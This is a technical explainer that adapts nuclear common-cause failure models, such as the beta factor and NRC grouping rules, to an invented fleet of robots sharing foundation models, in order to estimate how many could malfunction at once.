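# Common-cause failure models for robot fleets: estimating how many robots could misbehave at once

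## Why separate robots can fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components, within a stated time window, from one shared cause. The study of these failures developed around nuclear reactors, whose safety depends on duplicate equipment. A plant keeps two pumps where one would do, but the spare helps little if whatever stops one pump also stops the other. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for this kind of failure, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for reviewers at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Engineers have since developed common-cause failure models, which estimate how often several supposedly separate machines fail together. Engineers in spaceflight and industrial safety also deal with the problem.

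Robot fleets can also have common-cause failures. An operator may run thousands of robots from several makers, each robot with its own body, battery and computer. If several of those makers started from the same trained model, a defect in that model may be present in all of their robots. The operator then needs to know the largest number of robots likely to misbehave at once, because that number determines how many people must be on hand to deal with them. Models for estimating this kind of number are established practice for reactors. There appears to be no published application to robot fleets, so every fleet calculation below applies the reactor method to an invented fleet.

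### When multiplying probabilities goes wrong

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates how often a system fails from the failure probabilities of its parts and the ways those failures combine. The NRC first developed such assessments for power plants in the 1970s, and its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes risk in terms of what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. An analyst begins with an initiating event, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimates its frequency per year. An event tree then maps what could happen next, branching according to whether each safety system works. For each system, a fault tree traces the combinations of part failures (this pump and that valve) that would disable it. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along one path through the event tree gives the frequency of that path. Adding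 the frequencies of all paths that end in a damaged reactor core gives the plant's core damage frequency, the main result of the basic assessment described in the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

The weak point is the multiplication. Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, needs only one of them, and finds that each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Multiplying gives 1/100 × 1/100, so both should fail once in 10,000 attempts. That is right only if the failures are independent, meaning that news of B's failure would not change anyone's estimate for A. The rule that always holds, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, take as their starting point, is

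P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails, given that B has failed) × P(B fails).

Now suppose the pumps tend to fail for the same reasons, so that when B has failed, the chance that A has failed too is 1 in 10. Both pumps then fail together once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, although each pump still fails only once in 100 attempts. Assuming independence causes a larger error with a third pump. Three independent pumps would all fail together once in a million attempts, but a cause shared by all three can disable them at the same time.

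Rausand and Lundteigen call this positive dependence, and they treat common-cause failure and cascading failure as two forms of it. If a stalled robot blocks an aisle and the robots behind it stop, they have failed because of the first robot, not a shared cause. The distinction matters when counting how many robots could fail at once, because a cascade depends on the layout of the building, while a common-cause failure can reach robots that have never been near each other.

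Analysts can add shared causes to a fault tree in two ways. When they know the cause and have data on it, they add it as a separate event. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors fed through one tap, which solids can plug. For all the causes that nobody has listed or measured, analysts add a single event and estimate its probability with a common-cause failure model. The simplest of these models uses one number, the beta factor.

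### The parts of a shared cause

Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic cause of the failure, which an engineer would have to correct to prevent a repeat. The coupling factor is the shared property, such as design, software, maintenance or environment, that lets one cause affect several components.

Two invented cases from a nuclear plant illustrate the difference between a root cause and a coupling factor. Suppose two pumps draw water through a shared pipe, called a header, and both lose suction at once. Whatever interrupted the flow in the header is the root cause, and the header is the coupling factor, because with separate pipes the same interruption would have stopped only one pump. Or suppose several emergency diesel generators fail because their roll pins, small metal pins that hold moving parts together,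 all came from one bad manufacturing process. That process is the root cause, and the pins' common origin is the coupling factor.

A badly made pin is a latent fault, a defect that is present in every copy but causes no failure until a trigger occurs. For a weak pin, the trigger would be a load that a sound pin could bear. Several generators could stand by for months with the same weak pin, and then their pins could all break in the same emergency, when the generators all have to start.

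Robots that run identical software can share the same faults. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on instrumentation and control (I&C), contrasts software with older analog equipment, where engineers attributed common-cause failure to slow processes such as corrosion and wear. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the day someone writes them or introduces them in an update. Identical software modules that receive the same inputs can be expected to respond identically. According to the IAEA, a common-cause failure therefore requires both a fault shared by several components and a triggering event that reaches them concurrently, meaning that the failures occur too close together for anyone to repair or recover the equipment in between. In its 2024 guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory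 Commission (NRC) also lists identical copies of software among the features that can leave duplicate safety systems open to common-cause failure, and warns that the usual testing can miss design defects.

This reasoning applies only partly to robots. The duplicate channels of a reactor protection system watch the same reactor, so an odd signal that causes one channel to fail is likely to reach the others within moments. Robots in different buildings look at different scenes, and two of them may carry the same fault for years without meeting its trigger in the same week. Other triggers do not depend on the scene. The IAEA notes that a trigger may relate to time, data or hardware, and a fault tied to a particular date would surface in every building at once. So the number of robots that fail together depends on how many carry the fault and how many of those meet the trigger within the window.

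Fields define failing "together" differently. Rausand and Lundteigen found no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure after almost five decades of work on it. A nuclear definition they quote requires the failures to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while NASA's 2002 guide allows them to be spread over a whole mission. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 counts only failures that bring down the whole system. That suits a reactor trip system but fits a fleet badly, since 300 misbehaving robots out of 10,000 are a serious event even though the other 9,700 are still working.

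### Why robots from different makers share a model

A foundation model is a large trained model that several makers adapt for their own products. In robotics, the typical example is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026), an opinion piece by a hardware executive at an agricultural robotics company, describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as one, along with OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on 970,000 recorded episodes of robots handling objects.

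Makers share these models because training one from scratch is expensive. In a 2026 announcement, Nvidia said it takes "enormous capital and expertise" and offered its own open models as a way to avoid the costly first stage of training. A maker that adopts such a model runs it, tunes it on data from its own robot and then tests the result on the actual machine. Running a model with openpi, the code that the startup Physical Intelligence publishes for its models, requires a graphics processor with more than 8 gigabytes of memory, according to the hardware requirements cited by Jayaraj. Retuning the whole model takes 70 gigabytes, while a method called LoRA takes 22.5. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so any defect in the shared model carries over to the maker's robots unless the added parameters happen to mask it.

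Several makers have already chosen the same supplier. On March 16, 2026, Nvidia announced that AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines were adopting its GR00T N models for their humanoid robots (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia builds partnerships in effort to connect AI-driven robots*, 2026). On June 1, Nvidia (2026) announced a reference design for research laboratories that combines a Unitree H2 Plus humanoid, hands from Sharpa, Nvidia's own onboard computer and the GR00T software and models. Laboratories that build to that design will share four coupling factors (the body, hands, computer and model), while the companies in the March announcement have one known coupling factor in common, the model.

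The seller's announcements establish that different makers are building on one family of models, but not how many robots run it, in which version, or how much of each robot's behavior it controls. Jayaraj gives reasons to expect less uniformity than a list of adopters suggests. Each robot's own controller turns the model's output into motor commands, and in Jayaraj's account, robots at customer sites usually go wrong for local reasons, such as a shifted camera, a moved fixture, or a worn tool. Jayaraj writes that a fault on one production line often does not carry over to the next. This is one engineer's experience, mainly of machines that handle objects, but it fairly describes the failures that strike robots one at a time. A defect in the shared model would add to these local failures, which do not protect against it.

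### The example fleet

In an invented fleet of 10,000 robots from several makers, each robot has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour of starting to misbehave, so a single robot misbehaves a little less than once a year on average. These numbers and everything computed from them are illustrative.

Assume first that the robots fail independently. The average number that start to misbehave in an hour is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. For a large number of independent chances, each of them small, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k events when the average is λ:

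P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. With λ = 1 the formula becomes P(k) = 0.368 / k!. No robot misbehaves in about 37% of hours, exactly one does in another 37%, and two do in 18%. Large counts quickly become rare because k! grows fast.

The probability that nine or more robots misbehave in any one hour is 0.368 × (1/9! + 1/10! + …), or about 1.1 in a million. If the 8,760 hours in a year are also independent of one another, the chance that none of them reaches nine is (1 − 0.000001125)^8,760, or 0.990. So there is a 99% chance that no more than 8 robots misbehave in the worst hour of the year.

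| Robots that start to misbehave in the same hour | Chance in any one hour | Expected number of such hours per year | Chance of a year with no such hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 5,537 | practically 0 |
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 703 | practically 0 |
| 5 or more | 0.37% | 32 | practically 0 |
| 6 or more | 0.059% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 0.0083% | 0.73 | 48% |
| 8 or more | 0.0010% | 0.090 | 91% |
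| 9 or more | 0.00011% | 0.0099 | 99% |

*Illustration: 10,000 independent robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour.*

In most years, six or seven robots would misbehave in the worst hour. An operator with enough staff to handle eight at a time would have too few about once a century.

The calculation makes two simplifications. First, it treats robots that start to misbehave within the same clock hour as misbehaving at once. That is reasonable if an episode lasts about an hour, but if each one lasted five hours, an average of five robots would be misbehaving at any moment. Second, it treats all hours as alike. A fleet that works harder by day than by night has more trouble by day, which somewhat raises the number of robots that misbehave in the worst hour, even without a shared fault.

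Neither correction changes the result much, and neither would a large error in the robots' estimated reliability. If every robot were ten times as likely to misbehave, the fleet would average ten cases an hour, but the 99% figure for the worst hour would rise only from 8 to 28.

Sharing can do far more than that without changing any individual robot's failure rate. Suppose the robots never fail singly, but once every 10,000 hours on average (about 14 months), a single trigger reaches a fault that all 10,000 carry. Each robot still has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of starting to misbehave. Testing one robot at a time, for however long, would give the same failure rate as in the independent fleet, but the worst hour would involve the whole fleet. In real fleets, the worst hour presumably involves somewhere between 8 and 10,000 robots, and the remaining question is how far above 8 shared parts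 push that number.

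## Define the failure, the time window and the groups

Before estimating where a fleet's worst hour falls between those limits, an analyst has to decide what counts as misbehaving, how close together in time the cases must be, and which robots could fail from the same cause. Reactor analysts have established rules for making these decisions about pumps, valves and generators, but some of those rules need changing for robots.

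### What counts as misbehaving

A failure mode is a particular way of failing, and reactor analysts estimate the probability of each mode separately. A standby pump may fail to start, or it may start and then fail to run. Analysts who follow the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's staff, give these two events different probabilities. For diesel generators, they also separate failures in the first hour of running from those in the next 23 hours.

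Risk analysts judge failure by what the plant needs, which may be less than what is in the specification. If a pump rated at 600 gallons per minute delivers 500, and 500 is enough, the pump has not failed. If a diesel generator takes 20 seconds to start and pick up its load when the rules allow 10, the operator may have to report it to the regulator, but analysts still count it as a success if the power arrives in time. Similarly, a robot that packs boxes at half its usual speed has not failed if the line keeps moving.

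A robot can fail by stopping, acting wrongly or acting dangerously. In the example fleet, a robot stops when it halts and needs a person to restart it. It acts wrongly when it keeps moving but does something other than its task, such as putting parts in the wrong bin. It acts dangerously when it breaks a limit on speed, force or permitted area. Suppose that, on average, ten of the 10,000 robots stop each hour, one starts to act wrongly each hour, and one acts dangerously every hundred hours. The earlier rate of 1 in 10,000 per robot per hour is then the rate at which robots start to act wrongly, and from here on "misbehaving" in the example fleet means acting wrongly.

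Stops and dangerous actions need separate estimates, partly because a stopped robot can often wait for a technician and a dangerous one cannot. Pooling them would also hide how much shared causes contribute to each. Suppose a fleet averages ten stops and one dangerous action an hour, and shared causes produce 1% of the stops and 10% of the dangerous actions. Shared causes then account for 0.1 stops and 0.1 dangerous actions an hour, or 0.2 of the 11 failures. That pooled share of 1.8% understates the shared part of the dangerous actions more than fivefold.

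One shared fault can also cause different failure modes in different robots. If maker A fits a monitor that halts a robot when its movements look odd, and maker C does not, the same faulty component could stop A's robots and leave C's acting wrongly. The NRC's standard models would leave out part of such an event, because they combine only failures of the same mode. With three diesel generators, they include the case where a shared cause makes two fail to run and the third independently fails to run, but not the case where the third fails to start. The NRC expects the omission to matter little in most reactor assessments. In a fleet it could leave out thousands of robots, so an operator planning how many staff to keep on hand should add up the robots affected across all the failure modes that one cause could produce.

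Repeated and unexplained failures also need a rule. The NRC allows analysts to count several failures of one component in quick succession as a single failure if botched maintenance after the first led to the rest. Under that rule, a robot that misplaces parts, gets a restart that does not fix the problem, and misplaces parts again an hour later would count as one failure. When a failure does not recur in testing and nobody can find its cause, NRC analysts still count it, assuming it was recoverable and lasted for a suitable period, such as one test cycle. Robots with learned models will probably produce many such cases, since a wrong action may depend on an arrangement of objects and light that nobody can recreate.

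### What counts as "at once"

In reactor assessments, the window is usually the mission time, the period for which a component must work to do its job. The NRC sets it at 24 hours for almost every component and accident sequence, and wants exceptions to be rare. Its analysts use 24 hours even for earthquakes and high winds, after which a plant might need its safety equipment for much longer, as long as the plant reaches a safe and stable state within the 24 hours. A working fleet has no such end point, so its operator has to choose a window on some other basis.

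Even in reactor work, treating all failures within the 24-hour window as simultaneous can exaggerate the danger. If one generator fails at hour 2 and another at hour 20, the plant is better off than if both fail at the start, because the first may be back in service, or outside power may have returned, before the second fails. The NRC's models therefore correct some blackout scenarios for the assumption that every generator that fails to keep running does so at time zero.

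For robots, the choice between a one-hour and a one-day window matters most when they encounter the trigger for a latent fault at different times in different places. Suppose 8,000 robots carry a fault, and each encounters the trigger once and then starts to misbehave.

| Trigger | Robots that start to misbehave within one hour | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One moment worldwide, such as a date in universal time | 8,000 | 8,000 |
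| Local midnight, with the robots spread evenly over eight time zones | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| A local condition that each robot meets at a random time in one day | about 330 | 8,000 |
| A local condition that each robot meets at a random time in 100 days | about 3 | 80 |

*Illustration: 8,000 robots with the same latent fault. The last two rows give averages.*

In the second and third rows, the daily count is 8,000, although far fewer robots start to misbehave in any one hour. In the last row, the hourly count alone could hide the shared fault. Without any shared fault, there is a 99% chance that no more than 8 robots in the example fleet start to misbehave in the worst hour of the year, and an hour with 11 could be mistaken for chance. The same Poisson calculation for a day, with an average of 24 cases, gives a 99% chance of no more than 46 on the worst day of the year, so 270 in a day is clearly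 too many to be chance. Longer windows make it easier to recognize that scattered failures have one cause.

For staffing, the useful window is how long a misbehaving robot needs someone's attention, so the count depends on repair speed as well as on the fault and its trigger. If each robot in the third row recovers after an hour, about 330 need help at any moment during that day. If each stays faulty until its maker sends a correction the next morning, the number rises through the day to 8,000.

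The time window stays at one hour or one day, regardless of how long the fault has been present. The NRC uses the term exposure time for the period in which a failed or degraded part is reasonably known to have been in that state, usually including repair time. If an update introduces a fault on March 1 and a corrected version replaces it on March 22, the exposure time is three weeks, or 504 hours in which each robot could encounter the trigger.

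The example fleet uses a one-hour window and episodes that last about an hour. A real operator should use a sliding window rather than fixed clock hours. Otherwise, a burst of 300 cases between 1:45 and 2:15 could appear in the records as 150 cases in each of two hours.

### Which robots belong in one group

A common-cause group is a set of similar components judged able to fail from the same cause. Analysts look for these groups by asking what the components share. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guidelines on modeling common-cause failures, groups these shared features, called coupling factors, under hardware, operation and environment, all of which have counterparts in a robot fleet.

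| Coupling factor | Reactor example | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, including design and manufacture | Generators of one design | Shared weights (a model's trained parameters), or the same perception component |
| Operation, including maintenance | One crew working from one procedure | Shared updates from one maker, or shared operators who give many robots the same instruction |
| Environment | Sea grass clogging the screens on several water intakes | Shared sites, with the same lighting, floor or wireless network |

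*The robot counterparts are a transfer from reactor practice.*

Robots that share weights and robots that share an update can be different groups, though they overlap. A flaw present in a foundation model since its first training reaches every robot built on that model. A flaw in one maker's latest release reaches only the robots that have installed it. If maker A sends the release to 500 robots first and waits a week before sending it to more, the group for that flaw is 500 robots in the first week and perhaps 5,000 in the second. A fleet's groups may therefore change with each release, whereas an analyst seldom needs to revise a list of a plant's pumps.

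Knowing the coupling factors is not enough to decide which machines belong in a group. The US standard for reactor risk assessments requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. According to the NRC, analysts have no guidance on how to weigh these factors, for example on when a different manufacturer is reason enough to separate two similar machines. The agency's modelers choose the groups in its own models based on their experience and expectations, and on what they can learn from the plants' assessments.

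The NRC normally groups only components that belong to the same system of the same reactor and can stand in for one another. For example, the check valves on the suction and discharge sides of a set of pumps form two separate groups. Motor-operated valves, circuit breakers and fans appear in many systems and may share a design and a maintenance crew, but the NRC's models don't include them failing together across systems. In a footnote, the agency calls this approach "nonconservative", meaning it tends to make a plant look safer than it is. It asks analysts to consider the wider effect whenever a problem involves a part that several systems use.

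One reason for the limit is that analysts code past failures for the NRC's database one reactor and one component type at a time, so the records contain little information about wider groups. The other reason is that a group spanning several systems would be too large and complex for the existing models, and few recorded events could support estimates for it.

Grouping machines by type can miss failures in parts that different types share. In 1998, this kind of failure occurred at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Some of its auxiliary feedwater pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, which made it less likely that one problem would disable them all. But the packing, which seals a pump's shaft, failed in both kinds. Even so, the NRC advises against modeling similar parts inside different machines as a separate group, because it judges that the very limited data would add more uncertainty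 than the extra detail is worth. It accepts that this may understate the risk.

A fleet operator who followed the same advice would leave out the failures in question, because robots from different makers are different machines with a common part inside, like the pumps at Sequoyah. Grouping robots by their shared part departs from normal reactor practice, and an analyst who does so faces the problems that led the NRC to avoid it. The groups contain thousands of robots, and there are hardly any records of past events to estimate from.

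### Robots in several groups

A robot can belong to overlapping groups that share a maker, a foundation model or a perception component. Reactor analysts have learned to be wary of such overlaps. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the staff paper behind the handbook's rules on grouping, describes a plant with two reactors and five diesel generators. The plant's models had seven overlapping groups for each failure mode, including one of all five generators, one of the three from one manufacturer and one of the two belonging to one reactor. Each group added its own probability of joint failure, so the models counted some joint failures several times.

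The NRC staff proposed a single group in each reactor's model, containing that reactor's two generators and the backup generator that either reactor can use. These machines come from two manufacturers, but the NRC uses the same failure data for all of them. It groups redundant components with the same data because the standard models assign every member of a group the same total failure probability. When a backup generator has its own failure data, the NRC keeps it out of the main group, but acknowledges that shared maintenance and surroundings could still affect both the backup generator and the group.

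The same double counting could easily happen with a fleet. Suppose records show that shared causes of all kinds account for 5% of a robot's failures. An analyst who applied that 5% separately to the groups of robots with the same maker, the same foundation model and the same perception component would attribute 15% of the robot's failures to shared causes, three times the recorded share.

Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe a way to loosen the rules. The authors, who work for a company that makes risk assessment software, point out that standard models allow each failure mode of a component in at most one group. In an alternative called the Basic Parametric Model, analysts directly enter q_k, the probability that one shared cause fails a particular set of k components. For three pumps, where any one pump belongs to two possible pairs,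 the probability that a pump fails alone is then

Q_1 = Q − 2q_2 − q_3

where Q is the pump's total failure probability. With Q = 0.01, q_2 = 0.0002 and q_3 = 0.0003, Q_1 is 0.0093. Analysts can also skip the subtraction and leave Q_1 at 0.01. The pump's total then comes to 0.0107, which is 7% too high, but the component can now belong to several groups, because its own failure probability no longer has to be divided among them. Bäckström and colleagues consider the excess negligible in many cases, since events that disable many components usually dominate the result. The model also permits members that are not identical. Their software already offers the model, but the version they describe does not yet let users put one component in several groups.

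For the fleet, it is simpler to keep the subtraction and sort the causes. Each cause goes into the smallest group that contains every robot it could reach, so that no cause appears twice. A robot's total failure probability in the window is then

Q = Q_own + Q_maker + Q_model + Q_perception

where the terms cover causes that can reach only that robot, only its maker's robots, all robots with its foundation model, and all robots with its perception component.

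### Shared copies and shared devices

Thousands of robots may also depend on a single thing, such as a cloud service. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate this kind of dependency from common-cause failure in the digital equipment of reactors. They call a failure "internal" when redundant copies within a digital system fail alike, such as two programs that do the same job. An "external" failure is the loss of one digital system that many other components need. They note that external failures do not meet the traditional definition of common-cause failure. Analysts should instead write the dependency into the logic of the risk assessment, and the reactor models do not need beta or alpha factors for it.

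Suppose that maker B's 3,000 robots received their task plans from one cloud service, and that the service failed twice a year on average. The analyst would add the loss of the service to the fault tree as a single event with a frequency of two per year. Each outage would stop every robot that cannot work without the service. If 1,000 of the robots could carry on with a plan stored on board, each outage would stop the other 2,000. The analyst would not need to estimate how strongly the robots tend to fail together, because the system's design shows which robots depend on the service. If the analyst also entered the outages as joint failures in the robots' own failure records, the outages would be counted twice and the robots would look more prone to every other kind of shared failure.

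Both treatments can apply to one system. If the cloud service runs on two redundant servers with identical software, an analyst could use a common-cause model to estimate how often both fail together, which would give the frequency of the single event that stops the robots. If each robot runs its own copy of a foundation model on board, the copies form a common-cause group, whereas a single copy on a remote server is a shared device.

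Failure data for digital copies are scarce even in the nuclear industry. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked the laboratory to study whether the industry's operating records could be used to estimate failure rates and common-cause parameters for digital systems. The study was still unfinished when Ma and colleagues wrote in 2026.

### The structure of the example fleet

In the example fleet, maker A supplies 5,000 robots, maker B 3,000 and maker C 2,000. A and B each adapt the same foundation model, M, to their own machines, while C adapts a different one, N. All three use the same perception component, P, which identifies objects in the camera images. Every robot runs its own copies of its foundation model and P on board, so the fleet has no shared device like a cloud service.

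| Shared part | Robots that carry it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A's own software | A's | 5,000 |
| B's own software | B's | 3,000 |
| C's own software | C's | 2,000 |
| Foundation model M | A's and B's | 8,000 |
| Foundation model N | C's | 2,000 |
| Perception component P | All | 10,000 |

*Illustration: the groups in the invented fleet.*

A defect in N and a defect in C's own software could affect the same 2,000 robots, so the two can share one group for counting purposes. If another maker that uses N joined the fleet, the two defects would need separate groups. The example leaves out shared sites and shared operators, which in a real fleet would add groups containing robots from several makers.

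Each number in the table is the most robots that a defect in that part could affect, and a real event may affect far fewer. The robots in a group are also less alike than the generators in a reactor's group. A and B both start from M but tune it on different data, so a defect in M might survive in only one maker's version. Putting all 8,000 robots in one group is a cautious choice, made before anyone has tested how often the two versions go wrong together.

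## Make a first estimate with the beta factor

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study*, a US government risk assessment, gave the first guidance on modeling common-cause failure the same year. Rausand and Lundteigen call the beta-factor model perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It adds only one number, β, to what an analyst already knows about a component, so it suits a robot fleet with hardly any records of shared failures.

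### Splitting the failure probability

The analyst divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part, (1 − β)Q, comes from causes that affect only this component, and the second, βQ, comes from causes it shares with the rest of its group. Beta is therefore the fraction of the component's failures that have a shared cause. It is also the conditional probability that the cause was shared, given only that the component has failed.

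To get from one component to a group, the analyst assumes that a shared cause always fails every member at once. Two redundant pumps can then both fail in either of two ways, separately or from a shared cause:

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

Suppose two pumps each have Q = 0.001 and β is 0.05. The chance that both fail independently is (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000009, and the chance that a shared cause fails both is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The total is about 0.00005, or once in 20,000 attempts. Treating the pumps as independent would give 0.000001, about 50 times too low.

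Nearly all of the total comes from the shared part, so a third identical pump would barely change it. The chance of three separate failures is below one in a billion, but the shared 0.00005 remains. For this reason, Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, finds that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. More reliable pumps help more, but halving Q only halves the chance of losing both pumps, whereas it would cut that chance to a quarter if they failed independently.

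The same thing happens with equipment that stands idle between tests, such as a sensor that may have been dead for weeks before anyone checks it. Rausand and Lundteigen give formulas for the average probability that such a system is down when needed. Each channel (one complete copy of the equipment) fails at a rate λ per hour, and engineers test it every τ hours. With two channels, of which one is enough, the result is approximately

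[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

With three channels, of which two must work, it is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2

The second term, for shared failures, is the same in both arrangements. If λτ is 0.002, a single channel is down 0.1% of the time on average. With β = 0.05, separate failures contribute 0.0000012 in the first arrangement and 0.0000036 in the second, while shared failures contribute 0.00005 in each. Choosing one arrangement over the other therefore changes the total by only about 5%.

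### Where values of beta come from

Engineers get β from expert judgment, a checklist or records of past failures. Checklists also rely on judgment, but in a form that other people can inspect. In the checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, an assessor grades a design from "a" (worst) to "e" (best) on eight subjects, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. Each grade has a score, and β is the total score divided by 50,000. This gives a β of 0.30 if every grade is the worst, about 0.018 if every grade is the middle one, and about 0.001 if every grade is the best.

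Suppose an assessor gave a robot fleet the middle grade for everything except similarity, and the worst grade for similarity because the robots run the same trained component. The scores add up to 2,525, so β is 0.05, the value used for the example fleet below. But the worst grade for similarity adds only 1,750 points, or 0.035, so the assessor could not attribute more than 3.5% of the robots' failures to similarity, however much they have in common. That limit was chosen in 1987 and is little guide to robots that run identical copies of a learned model.

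Another set of lecture slides, Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, describes a related scoring method, the unified partial method, as the standard approach in the UK nuclear industry. Its users assume that β rises linearly with each factor's score. Rausand doubts that this is obvious, and notes that common-cause failures are too rare for statistics to confirm or refute it.

IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has its own checklist for estimating β in Annex D of Part 6. As Rausand and Lundteigen describe it, an engineer answers 37 yes-or-no questions, of which twenty are about physical design, ten about people and procedures, four about the environment and three about analysis. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, which read the sensors and decide whether to act, and between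 1% and 10% for sensors and "final elements", such as the valves that carry out the decision. Failures that built-in tests detect have a separate β.

Rausand and Lundteigen report several complaints about this checklist. Even designers find some questions hard to answer, such as whether all components are "conservatively rated". Using different kinds of equipment earns many points, although some industries avoid doing so because it makes maintenance errors more likely. The scores come without explanation, and improving one or two answers may not change β.

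Jones's simpler rule is that common-cause failures typically account for one tenth of all failures, but estimates for particular equipment can differ widely from this. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1.1% of failure events involve two pumps at once. Values of β from 1% to 10% are therefore all reasonable for hardware, and the choice greatly affects the estimate for a fleet.

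### What reactor analysts still use it for

Reactor analysts have largely replaced the beta factor with other models. The NRC says the US standard for reactor risk assessments accepts it only under Capability Category I, which requires the least detail. For the higher categories, the standard lists four other models. Plant owners typically use either the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds parameters to the beta factor for groups of more than two, or alpha factors, which count failure events by size. The NRC still considers the beta factor useful when there is little or no information about common-cause failures, or when a simple approach is enough.

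One such use is screening. In the NUREG/CR-5485 procedure, the analyst first adds to each group a single event that fails all its members, and gives that event a deliberately high probability. If the group still contributes little to the plant's risk, the analyst can skip further analysis of it and spend the time on groups that contribute more. A high beta for hardware might be 0.1, which is both Jones's typical share and the top of the IEC range.

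### The example fleet as one group

Suppose now that all 10,000 robots in the example fleet form one common-cause group with β = 0.05. Each robot still has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of starting to misbehave, so

- separate causes account for 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 per robot per hour, and
- shared causes account for 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 per hour, and strike the whole fleet at once.

The shared part comes to 0.0438 events per year (8,760 hours), or about one every 23 years. In each event, all 10,000 robots misbehave in the same hour.

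This does not show up in the average. Separate causes make 0.95 robots an hour misbehave, and the rare shared events add an average of 10,000 × 0.000005 = 0.05, so the fleet still averages one an hour. The share of hours in which no robot misbehaves also barely changes, at 39% compared with 37% if all the robots were independent. Five years without a fleet-wide event would not be reassuring, since there is an 80% chance of that even at this event rate.

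| Robots that start to misbehave in the same hour | Such hours per year, independent robots | Such hours per year, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5,537 | 5,372 |
| 3 or more | 703 | 625 |
| 5 or more | 32 | 26 |
| 7 or more | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 9 or more | 0.0099 | 0.050 |
| 100 or more | practically 0 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.044 |

*Illustration: 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour.*

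Small bursts become slightly rarer because fewer failures have separate causes. The shared event causes most bursts of nine or more robots, and its frequency is the same whether the operator asks about 100 robots or 10,000.

In about 4.3% of years, the whole fleet misbehaves at once in the worst hour. An operator who wants a 95% chance of having enough staff for the worst hour of the year could still plan for 8 robots, but one who wants a 99% chance would have to plan for all 10,000. When the robots were assumed to fail independently, planning for 8 was enough for a 99% chance.

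That jump occurs when β passes about 0.0115 and fleet-wide events become more frequent than once a century. At β = 0.01, a fleet-wide event happens about once in 114 years, and the 99% worst hour involves 9 robots. Above the threshold, the 99% worst hour involves 10,000. The threshold lies inside both IEC ranges, so two competent engineers could fill in the same checklist and reach answers a thousandfold apart. The frequency of the fleet-wide event is a better number to report because it changes only in proportion to β.

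Operators should also be careful about using β to track improvement. If the makers remove half of the shared causes, operators need to lower both Q, to 0.0000975, and β, to about 0.026. If they only halve β to 0.025, the formula raises separate failures from 0.95 to 0.975 an hour, although the robots are no more likely to fail separately. Rausand calls this behavior strange and says people often forget to correct for it. The C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones.

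The calculation also gives every maker's robots the same Q. For unlike components, Rausand and Lundteigen suggest using the geometric mean of their failure rates, but only if the rates are of similar size. Two robots with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million per hour have a geometric mean of 1 in a million per hour. Five percent of that mean is five times the better robot's failure rate from all causes, which is impossible.

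### Nothing between one robot and all of them

The beta-factor model assumes that a failure event involves either one component or the whole group. This is no restriction for two pumps, since one and two are the only possible numbers of failures, but for larger groups it conflicts with the evidence. The reactor records that Ma and colleagues summarize contain 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020. Adding up their five periods, only 69 of these events (17%) were complete failures of the group. Most reactor groups have only a few members, and a shared cause is less likely to reach all of 10,000 robots than all of four generators. But the beta factor gives the same probability of losing the whole group at either size.

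A more serious problem for an operator is that β does not determine how often large events happen. In the example fleet, shared causes produce 5% of all failures, or about 438 robot failures a year on average, but these could occur in many small events or a few large ones.

| Robots that misbehave in each shared event | Shared events per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 (one in 2.3 years) |
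| 10,000 | 0.044 (one in 23 years) |

*Illustration: four fleets of 10,000 robots, all with the same failure rate per robot and 5% of failures from shared causes.*

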